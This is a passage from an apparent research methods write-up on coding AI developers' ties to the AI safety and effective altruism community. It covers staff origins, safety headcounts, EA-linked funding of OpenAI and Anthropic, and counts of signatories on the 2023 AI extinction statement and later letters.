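Readers disputed how McAleese had counted the developers' staff. The version with 620 workers lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and one reader was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so low. McAleese replied that he had judged partly from published research agendas and had included only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He conceded that this could miss many people who spend part of their time on safety. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible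 AI objected that the estimate really measured employment at safety organizations, and said his own group had about 18 technical workers, not the 10 listed.

The dispute affects counts of staff origins less than estimates of the field's size, because the developers' own teams do not belong on a list of source organizations. Excluding the teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta removes 90 of the 620 people. The remaining 530 or so, plus some whom McAleese missed, are the technical workers developers could recruit from outside. With a pool that small, even a dozen former members is a noticeable number for one firm.

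Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, instead asked how many people work on safety inside the developers. When the labs would not provide numbers, Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%. Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the method and results in full.

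The only figure for a single firm is 119 at Anthropic, which leaves 254 for the other three combined. Anthropic objected that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and said that safety work is spread across all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low but didn't offer their own. Yet Glass.ai counted broadly, including people with bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. Its figure for Anthropic is about three times McAleese's. Growth between the two estimates may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from different definitions of safety work.

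Even a perfect safety headcount would not measure where staff came from. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy team, moved to Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She adds one to Anthropic's safety headcount, but she counts as staff from an alignment organization only if she worked at one earlier in her career. A former METR employee who now trains models counts as staff from an alignment organization but not toward the safety headcount. Olson's figures therefore belong on the outcome side of the study, with the evidence on what developers do about safety.

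### People who leave, and people who move between developers

A researcher who leaves a developer for an alignment organization also creates a tie, but in the opposite direction from a hire. The community learns how the firm works, and the firm loses someone who shared the community's concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) were being "increasingly marginalized" there. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group on McAleese's list. Departures need their own column because adding his to OpenAI's ties would make the firm look closer to the community on the basis of a quarrel with it.

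Moves between developers are harder to judge. At Anthropic, Vallone reports to Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024. Both had done safety work before joining Anthropic, but at least some of it was at another developer. If former Anthropic staff counted as ties, Meta would have one through Anton Bakhtin, who worked on Claude before Meta hired him, according to Outlook Business. Ordinary competition for engineers would eventually give every firm ties to the community under that rule.

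The better rule is to search a person's whole career for an alignment organization and ignore any developers in between. Someone who went from METR to OpenAI and then to Meta counts as a tie for Meta, but someone who has worked only at OpenAI and Meta does not. Newer firms that develop AI should also be ignored, even if their names mention safety. Daniel Gross, whom Meta hired, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, but that company is trying to build superintelligent AI, so his time there does not give Meta a tie.

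### Where public records mislead

Safety researchers may be easier to find than their colleagues, because many publish papers and keep personal websites. This can inflate their share of the roster. For example, Firm A has 10 people from alignment organizations and 190 others. If the coder finds 9 of the 10 but only 95 of the others, the share calculated from the roster is 8.7%, while the true share is 5%. Dividing the 9 by the firm's reported headcount of 200 gives 4.5%, which is much closer.

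Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many people both missed. Suppose a coder finds 60 of a developer's former alignment staff on LinkedIn and 40 in author lists, with 24 names in common. The author lists include 24 of the 60 people found on LinkedIn, or 40%. If they include 40% of all such staff, the true total is 100. The coder has found 76 different people, so about 24 are missing. This estimate assumes that people on LinkedIn are as likely to appear as authors as people who aren't. Well-known researchers tend to appear in both places, so the true number missing is probably higher.

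Secrecy may be making these gaps worse at the firms with the most ties. Huxiu, citing Revelio Labs data, reported that Anthropic was recruiting for 33 roles to counter insider threats in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and that OpenAI's total had risen from 9 to 22. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks. Employees at these firms have good reason to say less about their jobs online. If they do, the count will understate ties at Anthropic and OpenAI, and therefore the difference between the strongly and weakly tied groups.

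The largest bias is in comparisons between countries. LinkedIn closed its last service for mainland China in 2023, so a coder who relies on it will find few employees of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. For these firms, the coder should start from the author lists of their papers and search Chinese professional sites with a colleague who reads Chinese. Distance also limits whom a developer can hire. MATS runs from Berkeley and London, and a developer in either area can recruit its alumni without asking them to move abroad. Mistral, in Paris, has fewer such candidates nearby, and the Chinese firms would mostly have to hire from Chinese groups that a Western list leaves out.

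A zero for DeepSeek could therefore mean it employs nobody from an alignment organization, or the coder could not identify most of its staff. Comparing the roster with the firm's reported headcount helps distinguish these cases. If the roster covers less than half of the technical staff and contains no matches, the coder should enter "unknown".

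## Tracing funding linked to effective altruism

A grant or share purchase usually has a date and an amount, so funding ought to be easier to code than careers. It is harder to decide whose money counts and what total to divide it by. A donor to AI safety work led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. That sum is less than a tenth of one percent of what the company had raised by October 2026. A measure of ties could include either fact, but the first suggests strong ties and the second suggests weak ones.

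### Whose money counts

Nobody keeps a register of EA-linked funders, so the coder needs a rule for deciding which funders count. The rule could be based on how funders describe themselves, where they have given money, or whether they hold posts at EA organizations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Giving records are the best evidence of a funder's links to effective altruism because they include dates and amounts. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, clearly qualifies as a linked funder. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, and Open Philanthropy began as the body that directed its giving, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, qualifies through his support for the Survival and Flourishing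 Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried would have qualified in 2022 because of the FTX Future Fund.

Under one workable rule, a funder counts as linked to effective altruism (EA) if at least a quarter of its recorded giving in the three years before the transfer went to EA or alignment organizations, or if one of its leaders held a post at such an organization. The one-quarter threshold is a judgement, and the researcher should try other values. A funder's description of itself is a reason to look for this evidence, but should not alone determine whether the funder counts.

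EA giving is also broader than AI safety. GiveWell, an EA-linked charity evaluator, recommends charities that supply bed nets and malaria medicine. A donor who gives only to those charities is EA-linked but has no obvious connection to safety researchers. The coder should mark such donors so that analysts can exclude them.

For each transfer, the coder records the date, the amount, the type (grant, shares or a loan that converts into shares), any control rights such as votes or board seats, and the date the tie ended. She prefers grant pages, company announcements, securities filings and court records to press reports. If a source gives only the total for a round, she enters a range for each investor. She also has to check for duplicates. For example, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy each published a page about the same grant to OpenAI, and entering both would count it twice.

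### OpenAI's grant and board seat

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. That list did not include testing for dangerous capabilities, so any effect his board seat had on testing was probably indirect.

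Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI had significant revenue from elsewhere. By Hoffman's count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was not meaningful to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, namely a safety funder's endorsement. His reading of the motive is a guess, but a commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* also described Sam Altman as relaxed about whether the deal went ahead. If so, OpenAI had little reason to fear losing the money, and the grant is better evidence of exposure and control than of dependence.

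The effect of the board seat is harder to determine. Another commenter in the same discussion said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to know what a board would have done without one of its members.

OpenAI and Open Philanthropy also had close ties before the grant. OpenAI initiated the discussion about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy already considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned". Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A study that dates the relationship from the grant would therefore place its start too late.

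*What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* quotes Karnofsky telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had brought a board seat "for a few years". That is too vague to record as an end date, so the coder should look for a dated list of directors. With a cutoff of 31 December 2024, the seat is an ended tie, so it can count as exposure but no longer as control.

### Anthropic, FTX and DeepMind

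Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round on 28 May 2021. Tallinn led it, and the other named investors were James McClave, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. The announcement gives the total of $124 million but not how much each investor contributed.

Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* confirms the figure. Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. FTX and its executives put in at most $580 million, but the exact amount should come from the bankruptcy court's records. The share terms should come from the same records, since FTX's shares reportedly carried no votes.

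The sale needs the same check. Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, writes in *Anthropic's S-1* that the FTX estate sold a stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million. But Augment dates the investment to 2021, which doesn't match the April 2022 round, and $884 million may be the price of one batch of shares rather than the whole stake. The proceeds went to the estate, not to Anthropic. Resales change who owns a developer without giving it any money, so they belong in the end-date column.

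Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in January 2014. DeepMind was a British company, so the coder can look for the size of his stake in its filings at Companies House, the UK company register, and leaves the amount blank until it is found. The test for a funder also needs a date. DeepMind started in 2010 and effective altruism took its name only in 2011, so Tallinn's later giving cannot make his first investment EA-linked.

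| Transfer | Date | Amount | Control rights | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million grant | One board seat | After "a few years" |
| Tallinn, Moskovitz and others to Anthropic | May 2021 | Part of $124 million | Not in the announcement | Tallinn still an investor in November 2026 |
| FTX to Anthropic | Probably April 2022 | At most $580 million in that round | Reportedly none | Sale in 2024 |
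| Tallinn to DeepMind | Before 2014 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | January 2014 |

### Three ways to score Anthropic

The first measure is the share of a single funding round that came from investors linked to effective altruism (EA). Three of the five named investors in Anthropic's first round had EA links, if the Center for Emerging Risk Research counts. Without knowing how much each investor contributed, the share could be almost anything below 100%. Lead investors usually pay for a large part of a round, so Anthropic's ties look strong.

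The second measure divides the same money by the total Anthropic has raised. Both percentages in the table below are upper bounds, because they count all the money in a round as EA-linked, including Schmidt's.

| Date | Total raised or committed | First round as a share | First two rounds as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | 100% | – |
| April 2022 | $704 million | 17.6% | 100% |
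| May 2023 | $1.15 billion | 10.7% | 61% |
| November 2024 | $9.15 billion | 1.4% | 7.7% |
| October 2026 | $141 billion | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| November 2026, after listing | $246 billion | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The totals up to November 2024 are the sum of the main rounds that Financial Express lists, counting Amazon's two commitments of up to $4 billion each in full. They are rough, because Amazon may not have paid everything at once and the list omits some smaller investments. The $141 billion figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

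The last row adds the proceeds of the stock market listing. Investors paid $81.3 billion for shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but existing holders sold some of those shares. About $79.4 billion was due to go to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A private sale to technology companies brought in another $26 billion.

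Suppose a study counts a developer as strongly tied if at least 10% of all its capital came from funders linked to effective altruism. If only first-round money is counted as linked, Anthropic could be strongly tied in May 2023 but would be weakly tied eighteen months later because Amazon had invested, even if its early investors had sold no shares.

The third measure is the share of votes or board seats, which the size of an investment does not reliably indicate. After the listing, Amazon and Google will together own 28.4% of Anthropic but have no votes on ordinary matters, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Through a joint company, the seven founders hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Owners of ordinary shares divide the other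 49.9%, which includes the votes of Tallinn and Moskovitz. Their votes cannot be calculated from the prospectus because it does not name most holders of less than 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

Measuring ties by board seats could produce the opposite result. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors (57%), according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In 2025 its members were Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, Neil "Buddy" Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action had long received GiveWell's support. Coders might disagree about whether to count only Robinson as EA-linked or all three. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good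 governance rather than AI safety, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The trust put no money into Anthropic, so it belongs in a column for control, separate from funding. Augment describes the trust's power over the board as growing in stages, so a study with a cutoff in December 2024 should use the board as it was then, not the 2026 figure. The founders' 50.1% should stay out of the count, whatever the founders believe, because they are part of the developer rather than an outside tie.

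The share of all capital on the cutoff date is the most relevant of the three measures for a study of dependence, because it comes closest to showing how much an EA-linked funder could threaten to withhold. It is of little use for studying Anthropic's beginnings, because a company with no product may owe its existence to a first investment that later looks tiny. The researcher should therefore also report the first-round share, and report votes and seats separately from both.

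### Money that flows to the community

Anthropic's founders may eventually give EA-linked and safety organizations far more than their company took from EA-linked investors. All seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, Transformer estimated that this would come to about $37.8 billion at a company valuation of $380 billion. The prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* imply about $113 billion, which is 80% of the roughly $141 billion that the founders' 1.7 billion or so shares would be worth at the offer price of $83. The true sum is probably lower, because these holdings include stock options and some shares over which Dario Amodei has only voting rights.

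These pledges need their own column because they make safety organizations dependent on the developer. An alignment organization that relies on donations from Anthropic's staff has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, but Anthropic gains no reason to listen to it. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that its employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profit that might review the company from outside. These donations could also affect a study's outcome measures if reviewers went easy on their donors.

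The coder should separate promises from payments and note who received the money. People who sign the best-known EA pledge, run by Giving What We Can, promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark have all signed it, but it is not legally binding. Much of the founders' giving may go to global health, which would not tie them or the recipients to the safety community. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts it from the large labs. Transformer, which compiled these policies, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

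### The dispute over Anthropic's EA connection

In 2025, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

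Critics found this hard to believe, and some called it dishonest. By then Daniela Amodei was married to Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Her brother Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Critics also pointed to the early investments by Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, the trustees' careers, the founders' pledges, the number of employees with EA backgrounds, and Anthropic's hiring of someone to work on the welfare of AI models.

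Some people thought the answers were not as bad as critics claimed. One Anthropic employee, who identified as an effective altruist, thought the quotations were misleading on their own. He said the company was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large firm, though far less than an actual EA organization, and noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from within EA. Others suggested that people had avoided the label since Bankman-Fried's fraud, and some objected when a critic quoted an old wedding website. Several replied that the evasion did more harm than the label would have.

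The critics have the stronger factual argument, since the pledges, posts and investments existed regardless of what Anthropic's leaders called themselves. But their list mixes different kinds of evidence. The investments are evidence of funding, and the trustees are evidence of control. Employees' EA careers belong in the staff count if they included time at an alignment organization. Concern for the welfare of AI models is at most evidence of a shared belief, and a marriage is evidence of personal contact but not of funding.

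Self-description is especially weak evidence when a label has become embarrassing. After FTX collapsed, a person could stop calling herself an effective altruist without changing her donations, friends or opinions. A coder who relied on the Wired interview would then record a break in Anthropic's ties when only the vocabulary may have changed. Claiming the label can be more informative than denying it. Ben Mann, another early Anthropic employee, published a post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", which a coder can use as evidence of what he believed at the time. When someone denies the label, the coder should search for grants, pledges and posts, and base the score on any that turn up.

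### Developers that could hardly score above zero

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba had all been publicly traded for years by December 2024. They could fund AI from their revenue and didn't need a grant from Open Philanthropy. Investors who buy their shares on an exchange normally pay the previous owner, and the company is unlikely to notice unless the stake is very large. These companies' scores of zero for funding linked to effective altruism would therefore be the same even if all their researchers had trained at METR.

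Moskovitz owned Facebook shares because he had helped to found the company, and their rise in value funded Good Ventures, which then funded safety research. Meta received nothing from him as an EA donor, so his shares should not count towards its score. A coder who searched only for EA-linked shareholders might count them by mistake.

The Chinese start-ups lacked EA-linked funding for different reasons. The hedge fund High-Flyer created and funded DeepSeek, so outside funders had no obvious opening. Z.ai did take outside investment, but the EA-linked funders in the cases above are all American or European and would have been unlikely to back a Chinese developer. Either firm could work closely with Chinese safety researchers without ever receiving such money.

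For these seven developers, the coder should enter "not eligible" or "uninformative" instead of zero, though Google's entry needs a note about DeepMind's early investors. The other four, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, all sought outside money and could have taken it from an EA-linked funder. A zero for xAI or Mistral would be informative, provided the coder had checked the investors in each of the company's funding rounds.

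## Counting signatures on the 2023 statement and later letters

People at any developer can sign a public letter, including the seven developers that EA-linked funders could hardly have reached. The data are also easy to collect, because signatories' names, job titles and employers are usually on one web page. But Google DeepMind ranks first or third on the 2023 list depending on how the coder counts, and whether Meta scores anything depends on the date and on whose signatures the coder accepts.

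### What people signed in 2023

The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page, it was meant to open up discussion of AI's most severe risks and to let experts who worried about them see how many others did too.

Someone who signs this sentence accepts that extinction from AI deserves serious attention, without committing to any view of how likely it is, how soon it might happen or what anyone should do about it. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

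An earlier letter shows how much the wording matters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but two months later he signed the extinction statement. A coder who used the pause letter would have scored him zero, though nothing suggests that his opinion of the risk had changed between the two.

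People also sign letters whose demands they don't take literally. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, told a Senate subcommittee that he took it "spiritually not literally", according to CIO Dive. This is less of a problem for the 2023 statement because signing it commits people to so little, but for the same reason a signature is only weak evidence of shared belief.

### Four ways to count the list

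The loosest rule counts a developer as tied if anyone who works there signed, and a much stricter one counts only the chief executive's signature. The coder can also count the leaders who signed, or divide the number of signatories by the number of employees. The table applies the first three rules to the Center for AI Safety's list as it stood on 4 October 2024, before the study's cutoff of 31 December. "Leaders" here means founders and chief officers of the whole firm or unit, but not outside board members.

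| Developer | All signatories | Leaders | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 29 | 5 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 15 | 6 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 6 | 2 | No |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | No |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | No |
| Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | No |

The totals are minimums, because the page hides some names behind a "Show More" button. An incomplete copy from 31 May 2023, the day after the launch, has about 33 names from Google DeepMind, 15 from OpenAI, 10 from Anthropic and 2 from Microsoft. The developers therefore probably ranked in the same order at the start, but a study with a 2023 cutoff should recount these names from an archived original. The list doesn't date individual signatures, so the only way to date one is to compare successive archived copies.

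Google DeepMind has more signatories than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but fewer of them are leaders than at either of those companies. Counting leaders suits this study better than counting all signatories, because the main reason to measure shared belief is to check whether leaders' existing concern explains both the hiring and the testing.

The chief-executive rule is simpler but cruder. Google passes only because the unit is Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google as a whole, is not on the list. The Future of Life Institute contrasts the two men, quoting Pichai's remark at the 2025 AI summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

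xAI also fails the chief-executive rule, which is odd given who runs it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and told senators in September 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone. Musk clearly shared the belief, so a rule that depends on his signature misses it.

If one signature from any employee is enough, Meta has a tie. Meta had no signatories at the launch, but by October 2024 the list included a research scientist at Meta AI and a director of marketing science at Meta. Two people out of tens of thousands of employees are almost no evidence about the company, and coding both Meta and Anthropic as "yes" would hide a large difference between them.

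### Signatories per employee

Anthropic had more signatories per employee than OpenAI. With The Information's headcounts for late 2023, 300 at Anthropic and 770 at OpenAI, the shares are 5.0% and 3.8%. With the figures for the start of that year, 85 and 375, they are 17.6% and 7.7%. Anthropic's lead in late 2023 was small, since four fewer signatories would have put it at 3.7%, just below OpenAI.

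The coder can calculate how many employees Google DeepMind would need for the order to change. Its 64 signatories are 5.0% of 1,280 people and 3.8% of about 1,700. If it had more than 1,700 employees in late 2023, its share was lower than both Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It probably did, since DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group, that April. The coder should confirm the headcount from company accounts before reporting that the order reverses.

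The share of employees who signed describes Microsoft poorly. The firm has well over 100,000 employees and only six signed, but those six included its chief technology officer and chief scientific officer.

All employees may also not be the right denominator. The Center for AI Safety sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", which suggests that it was not seeking signatures from staff in roles such as sales. If so, technical staff and executives would be a fairer denominator. But the sorting was loose. Meta's director of marketing science is listed among the AI scientists, and one of OpenAI's signatories worked on bringing its products to market.

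Two of Anthropic's 15 signatories, Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse, also listed a university, as did three of Google DeepMind's 64. The coder should count people with joint posts, since they worked at the firm, and then check whether excluding them changes the ranking. It doesn't here, because Anthropic's 13 remaining signatories would still be 4.3% of its staff in late 2023.

### Employer at signing or current employer

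The Center for AI Safety does not seem to update the list when people change jobs. In January 2026 its page still listed John Schulman at OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman at the start-up Inflection AI. Schulman had moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left in early 2025. Suleyman had moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to run its new AI division.

A coder could therefore credit Schulman's signature to OpenAI, where he worked when he signed; Anthropic, where he worked on the study's cutoff date; or Thinking Machines, where he works now. Suleyman's signature matters more for the grouping. It counts for none of the eleven developers if the coder uses his employer at signing. If the coder uses his employer on 31 December 2024, it counts for Microsoft, which then arguably passes the chief-executive rule because he heads the unit that trains its models.

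More of these moves appear in a later letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies published in July 2026. Many people who signed the 2023 statement also signed this letter. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, posted a plain-text copy of the names and employers the day the letter came out. Seven people who had signed in 2023 from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, including Jan Leike, were by then at Anthropic, as was Joe Carlsmith, who had signed from Open Philanthropy. Anca Dragan had moved from Berkeley to Google, and Karan Singhal from Google Research to OpenAI.

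| Developer | 2023 signatories by employer at signing | After the moves visible in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 62 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 23 |
| Meta | 2 | 3 |

The second column is incomplete because it accounts only for people who signed both documents under their own names. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo signed from OpenAI in 2023 and has since left, but he remains in OpenAI's total. Even so, the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic shrinks from fourteen names to two. Matching names across the lists also requires the same care as matching careers. A Daniel Freeman signed from Google DeepMind in 2023 and a Daniel Freeman signed from Anthropic in 2026. The table doesn't count this as a move because the shared name isn't enough to show that they are the same person.

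Meta's third signatory is Dawn Song, who signed in 2023 as a Berkeley professor and appears in the 2026 copy as a Meta vice-president. Coding signatories by current employer would therefore give Meta a senior signatory, though not a leader as defined here. She joined Meta too late for her signature to help explain the company's tests of Muse Spark.

xAI is harder to place. It did not exist publicly when the statement came out, yet Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu appear on the list as its co-founders. They must have signed later, or changed their entries. Both have reportedly left xAI since. If the coder confirms this, coding by current employer takes xAI from two leaders to none.

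The Future of Life Institute seems to have mixed the two methods when it listed leaders who had signed. For OpenAI, it named Altman, the board member Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. It left out Schulman, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had signed as OpenAI leaders but no longer worked there, which fits coding by current employer. But for Anthropic, it named only four people and left out Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, two co-founders who had signed. A separate count is still needed, and the institute's figures are useful for checking it.

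The better main rule is to count each signatory under their employer at signing. That employer is fixed and public, and the count then shows what people were willing to endorse while they worked for that firm. This rule also keeps the indicator separate from the count of staff origins. If Anthropic hires someone from an alignment organization who signed in 2023, coding by current employer adds that hire to both indicators. As a check, the coder can repeat the count using each signatory's employer on the cutoff date. Current employer should not be used in the study, because hires made after the tests would change a measure that is supposed to predate the tests.

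### Firms with few or no names

A missing signature can mean that someone disagreed, was never asked, or was not free to sign, and the list doesn't show which.

The statement spread through personal contacts, which may not have reached every firm. CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon had signed at the launch, and still nobody had by October 2024. Perhaps no one at Amazon agreed with the statement, or perhaps no one there knew the organizers. Not knowing the organizers would also be weak evidence of distance from the AI safety community, though of a different kind from disagreement. Asking the Center which firms it approached would be more informative than recounting the signatures.

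Meta's case is clearer because its leaders have stated their views. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed, although the two researchers who shared the Turing Award with him had. According to the Future of Life Institute, LeCun later called worries about existential risk "complete B.S.", and Meta's president of global affairs compared the discussion to a moral panic. The coder can record Meta's zero for leaders' signatures as disagreement and cite these remarks as evidence.

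A developer whose leaders disagree with the statement may still want to test its models. In a 2024 interview quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Mark Zuckerberg treated deception by AI models as a longer-term, theoretical risk, but thought the focus on bioweapons made a lot of sense. An executive with those views could refuse to sign a sentence about extinction and still pay for tests of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Signatures therefore predict a firm's interest in testing for some dangerous capabilities better than for others.

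Company rules could also keep people off the list. The Center for AI Safety's sign-up form requires a work email address, a job title and an affiliation. According to its press release, the Center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. These checks make the list more trustworthy, but they also exclude people who support the statement only in private. A firm that discourages public statements will therefore have fewer names on the list than its staff's opinions would suggest.

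For DeepSeek, the restriction may come from the government. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to engage with the media without approval. DeepSeek's count of zero should carry a note about this. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI were also missing at the launch partly because they were too new. All three could have signed later, since TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* described the list as still open to signatures.

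By October 2024 the signatories included professors at Tsinghua University, a research scientist at ByteDance and a research director at SenseTime, so working for a Chinese firm did not in itself prevent signing. The absence of signatories from Alibaba and Z.ai is therefore slightly more informative than their lack of grants from American funders. It is still weak evidence, because having only two signatories from the whole Chinese industry suggests that the statement hardly circulated there.

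### Signing as publicity

In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. An executive who says AI could end humanity is also advertising how powerful his product is, and he may hope for regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. If firms' leaders signed for these reasons, counting their signatures measures public relations rather than ties to the safety community.

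Most people on the list are academics with no AI product to sell, which is a good defense of the statement but doesn't help an index that counts only developers' staff. A better answer for the index is that most of the developers' signatories are ordinary researchers and engineers, whose names have little advertising value.

The coder can check whether a chief executive held the same view before it could help sell a product. According to the Future of Life Institute, Altman published an essay in 2015 on why people should fear machine intelligence. That was years before OpenAI had a product, so a desire to boost sales doesn't explain his belief, though it may partly explain why he was happy to repeat it in 2023.

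Another weakness of the indicator is that a signature can stay on the list after the signer's views change. In 2023 Altman urged senators to license AI developers. By 2025 he was telling them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and he wrote that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". His signature is still on the list. Unlike a grant or a board seat, a signature has no end date, and few people ask to have their names removed. The coder should record it as evidence of what someone would endorse in 2023 and look for newer statements before treating it as a current opinion.

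### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

Two later letters offer a check on the 2023 list, provided the coder pays attention to how much more their signatories asked for.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell described the proposal more mildly in a comment quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

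On either reading, signing was harder for a developer's employees than in 2023, because it meant asking for limits on work their employers might want to do. Few signed. The Future of Life Institute found signatures from six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them corporate leaders. It found none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, did sign.

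This letter reverses the results of the chief-executive rule. Of the eight developers the institute checked, only Z.ai passes. A simple count still puts Anthropic first, but its lead over third place is two signatures, a gap far too small to rank firms with thousands of employees.

Zhang's signature is good evidence that he personally worries about superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence about Z.ai, which does not discuss extreme risks in its corporate communications, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's leaders did not sign, but a month later the company wrote that the risks of superintelligent systems were potentially catastrophic, and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. The missing signatures therefore don't show that OpenAI's leaders dismissed the danger. They seem to have disagreed with the signatories about a prohibition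 more than about the risk.

The institute also organized the letter whose signatures it counted. That gives it good access to the names, but a second coder should independently check the signatories' employers.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

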